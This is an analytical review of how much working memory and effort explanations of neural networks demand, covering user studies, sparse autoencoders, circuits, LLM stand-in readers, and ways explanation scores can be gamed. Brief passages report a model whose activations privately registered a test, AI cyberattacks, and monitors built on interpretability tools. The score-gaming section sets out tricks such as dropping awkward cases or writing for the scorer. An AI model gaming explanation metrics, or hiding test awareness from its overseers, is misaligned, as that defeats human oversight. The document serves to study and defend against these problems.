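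The fourth experiment, with 800 people, therefore left out the question about what the model would predict. People who could see the calculation still did worse on both unusual apartments (p < 0.001 for each). When a message pointed out the strange combination of rooms, the difference was no longer significant. This fits the idea that the details of the calculation distracted people from the apartment.

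To notice this mistake, a person has to compare the number of bathrooms with the number of bedrooms. The explanation doesn't include that comparison, so counting the explanation's steps can't measure how hard the comparison is. Predicting the model's output and catching its errors are therefore separate tasks T, each with its own cost.

Showing more of the calculation didn't reliably help people predict the model's output either. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight features and their weights did worse than any other group, including those who saw no calculation.

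The measures agreed more closely in Herm's *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (2023). Herm recruited 271 medical students and analysed the answers of 246. The students judged whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19, once without an explanation and once with each of five types of explanation of a neural network's classification. They rated their mental effort from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

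| Explanation | Median effort | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 72.6 s |
| How the network works overall | 5 | 55% | 51.7 s |
| What change to the image would alter the result | 5 | 65% | 49.8 s |
| Similar images | 4 | 68% | 60.1 s |
| Which parts of the image mattered | 2 | 87% | 34.5 s |
| Why the network did not give the other answer | 3 | 81% | 38.9 s |

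The explanations that felt easiest also led to the fastest and most accurate answers. Similar images were the exception. Students rated them as less effort than changes to the image but took about ten seconds longer with them. Herm reports a correlation of −0.86 between effort and accuracy, but it seems to be calculated from only seven averages, one for each point on the rating scale. That figure overstates how well a person's rating predicts whether they are right.

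Herm also combines the three measures into a score for mental efficiency, which rises with accuracy and falls with effort and time. Highlighting the parts that mattered scores 0.34, similar images −0.08 and no explanation −0.34. Herm first scales each measure relative to the other explanations in the study, so an explanation's score depends on which others it was compared with. A single score also hides the disagreement over similar images.

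The high accuracy may partly reflect trust in the network. Herm saw signs that the simpler explanations encouraged people to rely on the network too much, but didn't test whether people could spot its mistakes. Given the apartment experiments, we can't assume that the explanation people rated as taking the least effort would also be the best for spotting mistakes.

### Six dimensions of understandability

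In *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability*, Kushwaha, Srinivasa Ragavan and Roy (2025) propose replacing the separate metrics for code, text and images with a common framework. They derive six dimensions from models of how people perceive, remember and reason.

- **Perceptual quality** is how easily people take in the information. Existing measures include ratings of how concrete a word is and formulas for the visual quality of web pages and videos.
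- **Memory cost** depends on how many elements a person has to remember or recall and how these are connected. Kushwaha and colleagues place all three of the code metrics above here.
- **Pattern decodability** is how hard it is to find the useful patterns. Compression algorithms can estimate how varied the patterns are, and relatives of logical depth measure how much computation it takes to unfold them.
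- **Cohesion** is how closely the parts of a unit belong together. Software engineers measure it from the connections within and between modules, and psychologists from the overlap between neighbouring sentences.
- **Logical consistency** is how free the information is of contradictions. Logicians have several measures of inconsistency, some of which are expensive to compute.
- **Semantic fit** is how well a concept suits its place among other concepts. "Chair", for instance, usually works better than "furniture" or "Windsor chair". Kushwaha and colleagues found little earlier research that could help to measure it.

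Peak load and the reader's library belong mainly under memory cost, and the step count is closest to pattern decodability. The framework also covers contradictions and badly chosen names, which would not show up in any of the costs considered so far.

Five of the six dimensions have a formula or scale that researchers can apply to at least one kind of material. The experiments above support only memory cost as a predictor of how new readers will do on new material, and only for the time they spend on short, simple pieces of code. Kushwaha and colleagues acknowledge that user studies still have to establish whether these are the right six dimensions.

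The lack of a measure for semantic fit is a particular problem for explanations of networks, because researchers often explain a unit by naming it. A name such as "sentiment neuron" is short and familiar, so it scores well on length, peak load and new concepts even if it describes the unit badly.

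## What the costs say about real explanations of networks

Researchers have to decide how to divide a network before they can name its parts. Some look for recurring patterns in its activations, some split up its weights, and some trace the connections it uses for one task. Each approach has its own measure of how complex the result is, but none of these measures includes the work of reading the result.

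### Features and their length in bits

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of fixed patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Only a few features are active at once, and ideally each matches one concept. Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how few active features it uses, because asking people to rate the features is slow and expensive.

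Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed counting bits instead. They imagine sending a friend the dictionary, which turns features back into activations, together with a list for each token of which features are active and how strongly. The full description length counts both parts. The list for one token takes at most about

L₀ · (B + log₂ D) bits

where L₀ is the number of active features, D is the number of features in the dictionary and B is the number of bits used for each feature's strength. One autoencoder for GPT-2, an early language model, has 65 active features out of 25,000. With 7 bits for each strength, that makes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits, although the autoencoder has the advantage of being allowed some error.

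At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one feature would ever be active, so this useless dictionary would look ideal if we counted only active features. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding the two. Adding them, as their formula requires, gives about 2,006 bits. With this correction, the giant dictionary needs fewer bits than the raw activations, though still more than the real autoencoder.

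The giant dictionary is absurd because of its length, which the formula for one token omits. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave that length out of these comparisons because it is counted only once and hardly matters when there is a lot of data. But a person would have to learn the dictionary's new concepts, which may be most of the work. At one minute per feature, learning 25,000 features would take more than 400 hours. Someone also has to work out what each feature means, since the dictionary contains only numbers. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge this step in a footnote.

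They tested their measure on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders that reconstructed the images equally well. The narrowest dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, and the widest contained nearly whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest descriptions contained pen strokes that could be part of several digits. Strokes do seem the most natural choice, but this was the researchers' impression, which they didn't test on other people.

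Counting bits also helps to decide when to give a combination its own feature. Suppose features A and B are each active 10% of the time. If they are independent, adding a feature for "both A and B" lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If they occur together 9% of the time, the same feature shortens the description to 0.598 bits. The new feature lowers the average number of active features in both cases, but it saves bits only when the pair is common, which is also when people in the colour experiments benefited from learning a pair.

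A reader can't hold 65 active features in mind at once. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require "independent additivity", which means that the explanation of several features together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. For example, "big", "blue" and "bouncy" can each be understood separately when they describe a ball. The reader can then take one feature at a time, which adds steps but keeps the peak memory load low. Otherwise, the reader might have to consider how features interact, and 25,000 features form over 312 million pairs. But the property only covers how features add up to the activations. Later layers may still combine features in ways that a reader can't separate, as the parity network does with its inputs.

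A compact description may also be of little use for a particular task. AI Frontiers reports that Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users typed.

### Splitting up the weights

Features describe a network's activations, but a reader may also want to know how the weights produce them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split the weights into components that add up to the original network. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered across several layers. One component could contain all of these weights, and removing it should not change the network's output on inputs that don't involve the fact.

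The method looks for components that are simple and of which any one input needs only a few. For an input x, the quantity to minimise is

Σ_c s_c(x) · Σ_l rank(P_c,l)

where s_c(x) is 1 if component c is active on that input and 0 if not, and P_c,l is the component's table of weights in layer l. The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to build its rows. If all the rows are multiples of one another, the rank is 1. Because rank changes in jumps, Braun and colleagues use a continuous substitute during training.

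This count depends on the input, so it is closer to the length of a trace than to that of a list of weights. But it can still be a poor measure of a reader's effort. In the parity network, all six hidden units give every input a weight of 1, so the table of 36 weights has rank 1. The six output weights form a single row, so they also have rank 1. If we treat the network as one component, its total is 2, the lowest possible for a component that uses both layers. The hidden units differ only in their thresholds. Anyone reading account B has to learn what those thresholds do, but Braun and colleagues don't split them up or include them in the count.

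Braun and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of toy network whose mechanisms they already knew, and recovered them with small errors. They didn't test whether the components helped people. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a language model. The components it finds in the attention layers have specific, interpretable roles, but they typically span several attention heads. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The researchers also edit the model's weights by hand to change how it works. This is a demanding use of an explanation because the editor has to predict what a change will do.

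A reader of such a decomposition still has to find out when each component is active, interpret it, and work out how it affects the others. In the terms of Gauderis and colleagues, the method lowers the structural part of the cost but leaves the interpretive part to the reader.

### Circuits that people read

A circuit is the part of a network that does a particular job, usually drawn as a diagram of nodes joined by edges. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and others at Anthropic published attribution graphs, which show how the features active on a prompt contribute to one another and to the output. They made graphs for various behaviours in models that people use.

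Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that these graphs don't fully explain where attention heads get their information. The connections that hold across all prompts are also noisy, so researchers need a separate graph for each prompt to avoid the noise. A reader who has understood one graph may therefore have to start again with the next. An earlier method that built circuits from sparse features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. At one second per edge, reading 100,000 edges would take about 28 hours.

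Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead trained transformers to be easier to understand from the start. In the sparsest model, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the error low, fixing each removed node at its average activation. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

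The researchers mainly measure interpretability by the number of edges, which they describe as only a proxy. To see whether people could understand the circuits, they chose three that looked simple and studied them closely. Each took about a day of a researcher's time, including removing leftover nodes by hand and checking descriptions of nodes by changing their activations. In one circuit, they also merged nodes that seemed to do the same thing, which they warn can hide some of what a network is doing. A published diagram may therefore be easy to read because researchers have already done much of the work of simplifying and interpreting it.

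### What it costs to follow one circuit

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. First, an early layer computes two numbers for each token. The "quote detector" is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Then an attention head at the end of the string finds the token that the detector marked and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

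To measure the working memory and effort this explanation takes, we can take a reader who already knows what tokens and attention heads are. The reader has the explanation on the page, along with an input of ten tokens, one of which contains the opening mark, and must predict the closing mark. Checking a token, reading its type, copying the type and choosing the closing mark each count as one step. The reader checks all ten tokens, keeping their place with a finger. Each part the researchers named counts as one new concept.

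For comparison, we can cost the rule "close the string with the kind of mark that opened it" in the same way.

| Account | Peak load | Steps | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| The two-step mechanism | 2 | 13 | 2 |

The mechanism has a peak load of 2 because the reader must keep both the position and the type of the opening mark in mind when the attention head copies the type from that position. If an item in memory counts as 5 steps and a new concept as 10, the rule has a cost of 16 and the mechanism 43. Most of the difference comes from the mechanism's two new concepts, which the reader would only have to learn once. A reader unfamiliar with tokens or attention heads would have to learn those too.

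These figures are for following a summary in words. Checking the summary against the network requires the full diagram, where each of the 12 nodes could count as a new concept. Following the opening mark through the diagram takes 9 multiplications, one for each edge, and the reader would have to repeat some of them for the other tokens.

The rule takes less working memory and effort to use, and it makes the same predictions as the mechanism as long as the network gets the task right. But a mechanism can also predict mistakes, as another circuit shows. This circuit determines whether the network closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

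Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. A nested list with two opening brackets then averages 0.2 after 10 tokens, but only 0.02 after 100. A simple list with one averages 0.1 after 10, so a long nested list can look less nested than a short simple one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the network would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. They could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before it. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Someone who knew only the rule for closing brackets would have no reason to expect these mistakes.

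The effort needed to follow a circuit on one task doesn't account for everything its parts do. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 edges, and parts omitted from the simplified account add another 1,217. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models one by one, far more than in ordinary models. It also notes that a single weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. A name that suits a component in one circuit may therefore mislead a reader about its role in another.

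The costs above also exclude the author's day of work. If a model had 10,000 behaviours as simple as closing a string, one person explaining one a day, 250 days a year, would need about 40 years to explain them all. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours in more capable models to need extremely large circuits, which people may need automated help to read. Their sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, so the researchers don't expect to fully explain the most advanced models this way.

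### A manual for a large model

If a model's weights take up 10 terabytes and nobody can compress them much, a complete explanation of the model would also take up roughly 10 terabytes, about as much text as 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Using concepts that people already know might make the explanation 100 times shorter, though this factor is a guess. If each book takes 14 hours and a person reads for 2,000 hours a year, reading the full explanation would take about 70,000 years, and reading the shorter one would take about 700.

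According to the AI Frontiers commentary, a useful explanation probably could not fit in short-term memory, and shortening an explanation removes the unusual cases. Systems are often dangerous in these cases, and much of a model's complexity may exist to handle them. The commentary quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who argued in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved long ago.

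The manual could be shorter than the model, because a file of weights is not necessarily the shortest description of what they do. The parity network has 48 weights and thresholds, but people can describe its behaviour in ten words. We don't know how much of a large model can be shortened like this. Models also store many facts, and a list of facts can't be much shorter than the facts themselves. But the list is easy to use, because a reader can look up one fact without understanding the others.

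Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend what they call explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the most important mechanisms in a network. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this is true. The conjecture could hold even if an explanation were so long that nobody had time to read it all, because each part could still be understandable.

Some recent evidence is encouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model as interpretable. The two figures come from different models and methods, so they don't measure progress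 on a single scale. Cammarata calls the newer audits preliminary and says the result depends on what counts as one thing. One neuron, for example, began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Deciding whether that is one job or several is much like deciding what counts as one chunk.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. If this is right, readers may not need a separate dictionary of features. But even if each neuron's description took only ten seconds to read, reading the descriptions of a million neurons would take almost 2,800 hours, and the reader would still have to learn how the neurons work together.

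### Total cost and cost per question

The total cost of explaining a model is the cost of understanding everything it does. The cost per question is the cost of finding and following the part of the explanation that answers one question. The estimate for the manual is a total cost, while the string circuit's costs are per question. If only a millionth of a 10-terabyte model matters for a question, the relevant part of the manual is about ten books long. The hundredfold saving reduces that to a tenth of a book, which takes less than an hour and a half to read.

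A reader also has to find the right part of the explanation. Layers of summary could make this quick, because each layer narrows the search. With ten headings at every level, a reader can find one book out of 10 million in seven choices. This works only if the summaries reliably point to the right place, and somebody, or more likely another AI system, has to write them first.

Summaries work best for questions about something the reader can already point to, such as why a model gave a particular answer. They are less helpful for finding out whether a model would ever deceive its users, because a summary may leave out the one rare circumstance in which it would. A reader who wants to be sure might have to check every part of the manual, so the cost per question can approach the total cost. AI Frontiers quotes the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining things can lead people to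 look for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

Explaining even a narrow part of a network's behavior can take a lot of work. According to AI Frontiers, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance, so the explanation was narrower than it had seemed.

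Another approach is to answer questions without tracing the mechanism. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a target model's activations in ordinary text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used these descriptions to find cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but this did not appear in its output. They checked the findings with other methods. A person can read such a description in seconds and needs to learn few new concepts. But it describes only the activations at one point, not how the weights produced them or what the model would do on another input.

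### The shift away from complete explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards answering particular questions. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

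Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce, which is some evidence that the total cost is high. The people who judge it difficult have tried to produce such accounts and had good reason to want them to succeed. However, much of Lindsey's case is about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from reading their output. Anthropic also needs to investigate misbehavior by its models, including cyberattacks on real systems. These would be reasons to work on immediate problems even if a complete explanation were achievable in ten years.

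The change in priorities is also weak evidence about how much working memory and effort explanations require of readers. Most of the difficulty so far has been in producing complete explanations, and nobody has had one for a large model to give to readers. A team could fail to produce one because the mechanisms are too complicated for people to understand, or because its tools can't yet find them.

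Anthropic now uses monitors in production that are based on tools that turn activations into text, though Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A monitor must repeat its queries for each new input. At ten seconds per description, a person would need almost 2,800 hours to read a million descriptions, so other AI systems will have to do most of the reading.

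## What happens when the cost becomes a target

If AI systems write and read most explanations, their developers will need a score to train them on. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a language model's explanations of its own behaviour by how well an outside simulator can use them to predict what the model will do. An explanation's cost could also be used as a training score, with lower scores being better. But a person or program trying to lower the cost will look for the easiest way to do it, which may not make the explanation any easier to use.

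### Five ways to lower the score

In the earlier example, where an item in memory counts as 5 steps and a new concept as 10, account B of the parity network costs 41 on the page, and accounts C and D cost 11 each. An author who wants a lower number could call the whole network F and write "apply F", which takes 56 bits, fewer than any of the four accounts. With one step, one item in memory and one new concept, it costs 16. If the author claims that readers already know F, the cost drops to 6. But nobody can predict an output from "apply F". This trick is hard to forbid because account C also relies on a name, "odd". That name reduces readers' effort only if they know how to apply it, which the text doesn't show.

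An author can lower the reported peak load by splitting up the text. To remember account A's table, a reader has to hold 65 items in memory. The author could print the table on 16 cards with four outputs each, then report the load of one card, which is within Cowan's limit. But a reader who has to predict the output for any input still needs all 16 cards. Even with the cards laid out on a desk, the reader may not see the pattern. To check that changing any one input always reverses the output, they would have to compare 192 pairs of rows.

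An author can also put many operations on one line and count them as one step. Account B takes 16 steps, but "work out h1 − h2 + h3 − h4 + h5 − h6" looks like one instruction. Counting it as one step lowers the cost of B from 41 to 26, though the reader does the same work. If the reader did combine all six values at once, they would have to hold six items in memory instead of three, and the cost would go back up to 41.

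Leaving out awkward cases makes an explanation shorter and quicker to use, but wrong. If an author drops the last two hidden units from B, the output becomes h1 − h2 + h3 − h4, which takes 12 steps and has a cost of 37. This is right for 58 of the 64 inputs and wrong for the six that contain five ones. The two-part code doesn't prevent this omission, because the text gets 48 bits shorter, while listing the six mistakes takes about 36 bits, plus a few more to say how many there are. A test on ten different inputs chosen at random would miss all six mistakes about a third of the time.

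Finally, an author can tailor an explanation to whoever scores it. A language model was probably trained on text about thermometer codes and alternating sums, so it can use the seven-word description of the parity network without any definitions. If it stands in for a person who has never heard of either, the score will be far too low. Ratings by language models have a similar weakness. A panel of models rated the LENS explanations highly, but the explanations didn't help learners.

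| What the author does | Measures it defeats | Measures it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Names the whole function | Bits, peak load and steps | Length including definitions; tests of prediction |
| Cuts the text into pieces | Peak load, if scored one piece at a time | Bits; steps; peak load over the whole task |
| Packs operations into one step | Step count | Reading time; peak load, if the reader must do everything at once |
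| Drops awkward cases | All the reader's costs, and sometimes the two-part code | Faithfulness, if checked on every input |
| Writes for the stand-in reader | Predictions and ratings by language models | Tests on people |

### Language models that skip the explanation

Language models are attractive as stand-in readers because they are inexpensive. The largest experiment in *ConSim* covered 24,560 combinations of settings and cost about $7. The paper presents the stand-ins as an approximation that could justify later studies with people, not as a replacement for those studies.

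Two of those researchers have since found a serious problem with the method. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended the experiments and found that stand-ins could score well without the explanations. The classifiers sorted texts into categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative, or short biographies by profession. In most tests, the stand-in saw 20 examples, usually with explanations, and then predicted the classifier's answers on 20 new texts. It never got explanations for the new texts, because those explanations could have given the answers away.

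They tested three types of explanation: concepts found inside the classifier, scores for how much each word mattered, and reasons written by a language model. They used four language models, with up to 15 billion weights, as stand-ins.

The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A stand-in that ignored the classifier and always gave the right answer would therefore score about 50%. Yet on several sets of texts, stand-ins scored over 70% with only a description of the task and the category names. To reach 70%, a stand-in has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Many of the texts that misled the classifier evidently misled the stand-ins too.

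Explanations did little to raise the stand-ins' scores. For three of the four stand-ins, concepts generally raised the score by only one to three percentage points. Word scores produced a significant gain for one stand-in, and written reasons produced none. The fourth stand-in, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower on average with every type of explanation than without one.

The individual predictions also suggest that the explanations hardly mattered. Any two prompts, with or without explanations, led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of texts on average. On IMDB film reviews, stand-ins with no examples matched the true category over 90% of the time, but matched the classifier only about half the time. They were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's output.

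In one set of biographies, even the quality of the concepts made no difference to the stand-ins' average score. One method described a concept that counted towards "dentist", with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another offered only a concept that counted against it, with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty". Stand-ins averaged 71.2% with both. When the researchers explicitly told stand-ins to reproduce the classifier's answers, even when they disagreed with them, scores generally fell.

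Poché and colleagues suggest that the stand-ins answer mainly from prior knowledge of the task. They don't claim to have proved that the stand-ins don't use the explanations, which may have added little to that knowledge. Explanations helped most when the categories were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the stand-ins did worse without explanations and had more room to improve.

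*ConSim* tried to block this shortcut by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the stand-in had to work out what each label meant. Poché and colleagues got around this with the trick of naming the whole function, using an almost empty explanation that only names the category. When stand-ins could see the real names, it scored 0.2 points higher than no explanation. With the names hidden, it scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the best real method, because the word "surgeon" revealed what "Class_0" stood for. Banning the category names from explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a synonym would reveal just as much.

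The researchers recommend including this empty explanation in every such test and using more texts that the classifier gets wrong. They also recommend unfamiliar or difficult tasks, enough repetitions for stable results, and several stand-ins, preferably more capable ones, with results reported separately for each. Their own stand-ins were small by the standards of late 2026 and answered without reasoning first. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also have more prior knowledge of the task, which could make the shortcut easier.

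### Whether stand-ins agree with people

Some earlier work supports using language models as stand-ins for people. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) gave language models a study designed for people, which asked them to judge how helpful explanations were, make predictions and report their confidence. *ConSim* cites it as showing that conclusions from stand-ins tend to agree with those from people. Poché and colleagues also got roughly the same ranking of methods as *ConSim* when they repeated its experiments. But a ranking can be stable for reasons unrelated to helping a reader, as the success of the empty explanation shows.

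In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), explanations helped language models acting as readers more than they helped people. Readers saw a yes-or-no question and a language model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. Explanations raised average accuracy by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model acting as reader and by about 15 for a stronger one. For 28 people, who worked on a subset of the material, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

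The language models apparently could decline to answer, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation. Their individual predictions also didn't match people's well. On the questions that people answered, a language model made the same prediction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The explanations hardly helped people, but an author who used language models as stand-ins would have expected a large benefit.

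Good writing alone doesn't seem to raise scores much on this kind of test. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model rewrote the most important piece of evidence behind an answer as fluent prose. The rewritten evidence gave only very small gains over no explanation. Stand-ins may therefore be useful for discarding explanations that contain too little information, but a high score is not good evidence that an explanation will help people.

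### Readers who overestimate their understanding

People can misjudge explanations too, especially when rating their own understanding. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. In the original procedure, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), people rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about how each one works, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

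People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. An explanation of a network also describes a mechanism, so readers might overestimate how well they understand it.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that the illusion may arise partly because people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it. Someone who learns that a network "computes parity" could easily feel that they know how it works. Giving the whole function one name might therefore raise readers' ratings as well as lower the cost.

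In an experiment with 255 students, Gaviria and Corredor found that giving them a harder memory task while they rated their understanding had no direct effect on how much they overestimated it. But in an exploratory analysis, students who did worse on the memory tasks overestimated their understanding more. If other studies confirm this, readers who can't hold an explanation in mind may also be the least likely to notice that they haven't understood it.

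A researcher could ask readers to explain the network before rating their understanding. This would probably lower the ratings, but not necessarily make them more informative. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found that after trying to explain how a zipper works, people also lowered their ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms. A lower rating could therefore reflect general modesty rather than a gap in what the reader knows about this network.

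In several recent studies, explanations made people more confident with little or no gain in accuracy. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised people's confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 but their accuracy by only two points. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people doing a difficult task got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence increased. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments with 301 people by Mark Steyvers and others, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

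In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) compared how predictable a system feels with how well people predict it. They showed 200 people how a simple program classified 20 restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Some people saw no explanation, while others saw the importance of each word as a heatmap or a bar chart. The two displays contained the same information, but people who saw heatmaps rated the program as more predictable. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how well people predicted the program's classifications of new reviews.

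When the researchers added random noise to the program, people's predictions got worse, but they didn't rate it as any less predictable. The overall correlation between ratings and correct predictions was just 0.05. However, a more flexible analysis that accounted for other factors, such as trust, found that people who gave higher ratings predicted somewhat better.

Explanations can also raise accuracy and confidence together. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers judged whether to trust someone or something in 12 cases. With explanations from a language model, their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The effect of an explanation also depends on what a person already knows. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who couldn't solve a problem judged an AI's answer more accurately when they had an explanation, while people who knew the solution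 did best with the answer alone. Confidence can rise whether or not an explanation helps, so a rise in confidence is a poor score for an explanation.

### Defences and their gaps

Unless the library is fixed before authors start writing, they can claim that readers already know F. If the library also lists the operations that count as one step, an author can't count all of B as a single step. But the result depends on who chooses the library. A library for specialists would let authors use "thermometer code" without explaining it. Authors can also stretch the meaning of a word already in the library, as with the "sentiment neuron".

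Including the length of every definition in an explanation's cost gives "apply F" a high cost, provided that the definition is good enough for the reader to apply. At 8 bits each, F's 48 weights and thresholds bring the total to 440 bits, more than any of the four accounts. But if definitions count in full in every explanation, writers may avoid new concepts that would save readers effort over many explanations, as the break-even rule shows. Length also doesn't measure the time readers need to learn a definition, since a short definition can be very hard to understand.

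Requiring a minimum level of faithfulness limits how many awkward cases an author can drop. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) argues that explanations should pass automatic tests of faithfulness before researchers try them on people. Otherwise, a study may measure only a placebo effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision.

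The minimum has to be high, and it has to cover an account's steps as well as its outputs. The shortened version of B is right on 91% of inputs, so it would pass a minimum of 90%. A test of outputs alone would also pass account D, whose steps differ from the network's. Nobody can test a large model on every input, so an author may still be able to leave out rare cases that the test doesn't include.

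Researchers can also withhold the questions until after people have read the explanation. An author who knows which ten inputs the test will use could write a table of just those ten rows and get a perfect score. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but the choice of questions still affects the result. When Hong and Roth used seven methods to write the related questions, the effect of explanations on people's accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6. Random questions can miss every input on which the shortened version of B fails, so a good test probably needs some questions chosen to expose such failures.

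A comparison reader who gets no explanation shows how much the reader could have predicted anyway. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses this method, asking a language model to predict another model's answer with and without its explanation. The measure is then based on the gain

share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

In the experiments by Poché and colleagues, this comparison reduced a score of around 70% to a gain of a few points at most. But it doesn't stop explanations from leaking the answer, since the empty explanation gained 13.8 points. Adding a group that gets only the category names would reveal such leaks. The gain is also small whenever readers can already predict the model well, even if the explanation is clear and correct.

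Testing on new people is the best check on whether an explanation helps people, and it is also needed to correct for luck. Suppose an author tries 20 equally good explanations, each on 25 yes-or-no questions, and readers get 60% right on average. The best of the 20 will typically score about 78% by chance, and only a new test would show that its true score is around 60%. The new test also needs a group without explanations, because people, like language models, can use their own knowledge of a task.

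People can test only a small share of what AI systems write. If one explanation in 100 is misleading, a random sample of 100 will contain no misleading ones 37% of the time. Even when the sample includes one, readers may find it clear and convincing, so the test has to measure what they can predict after reading it.
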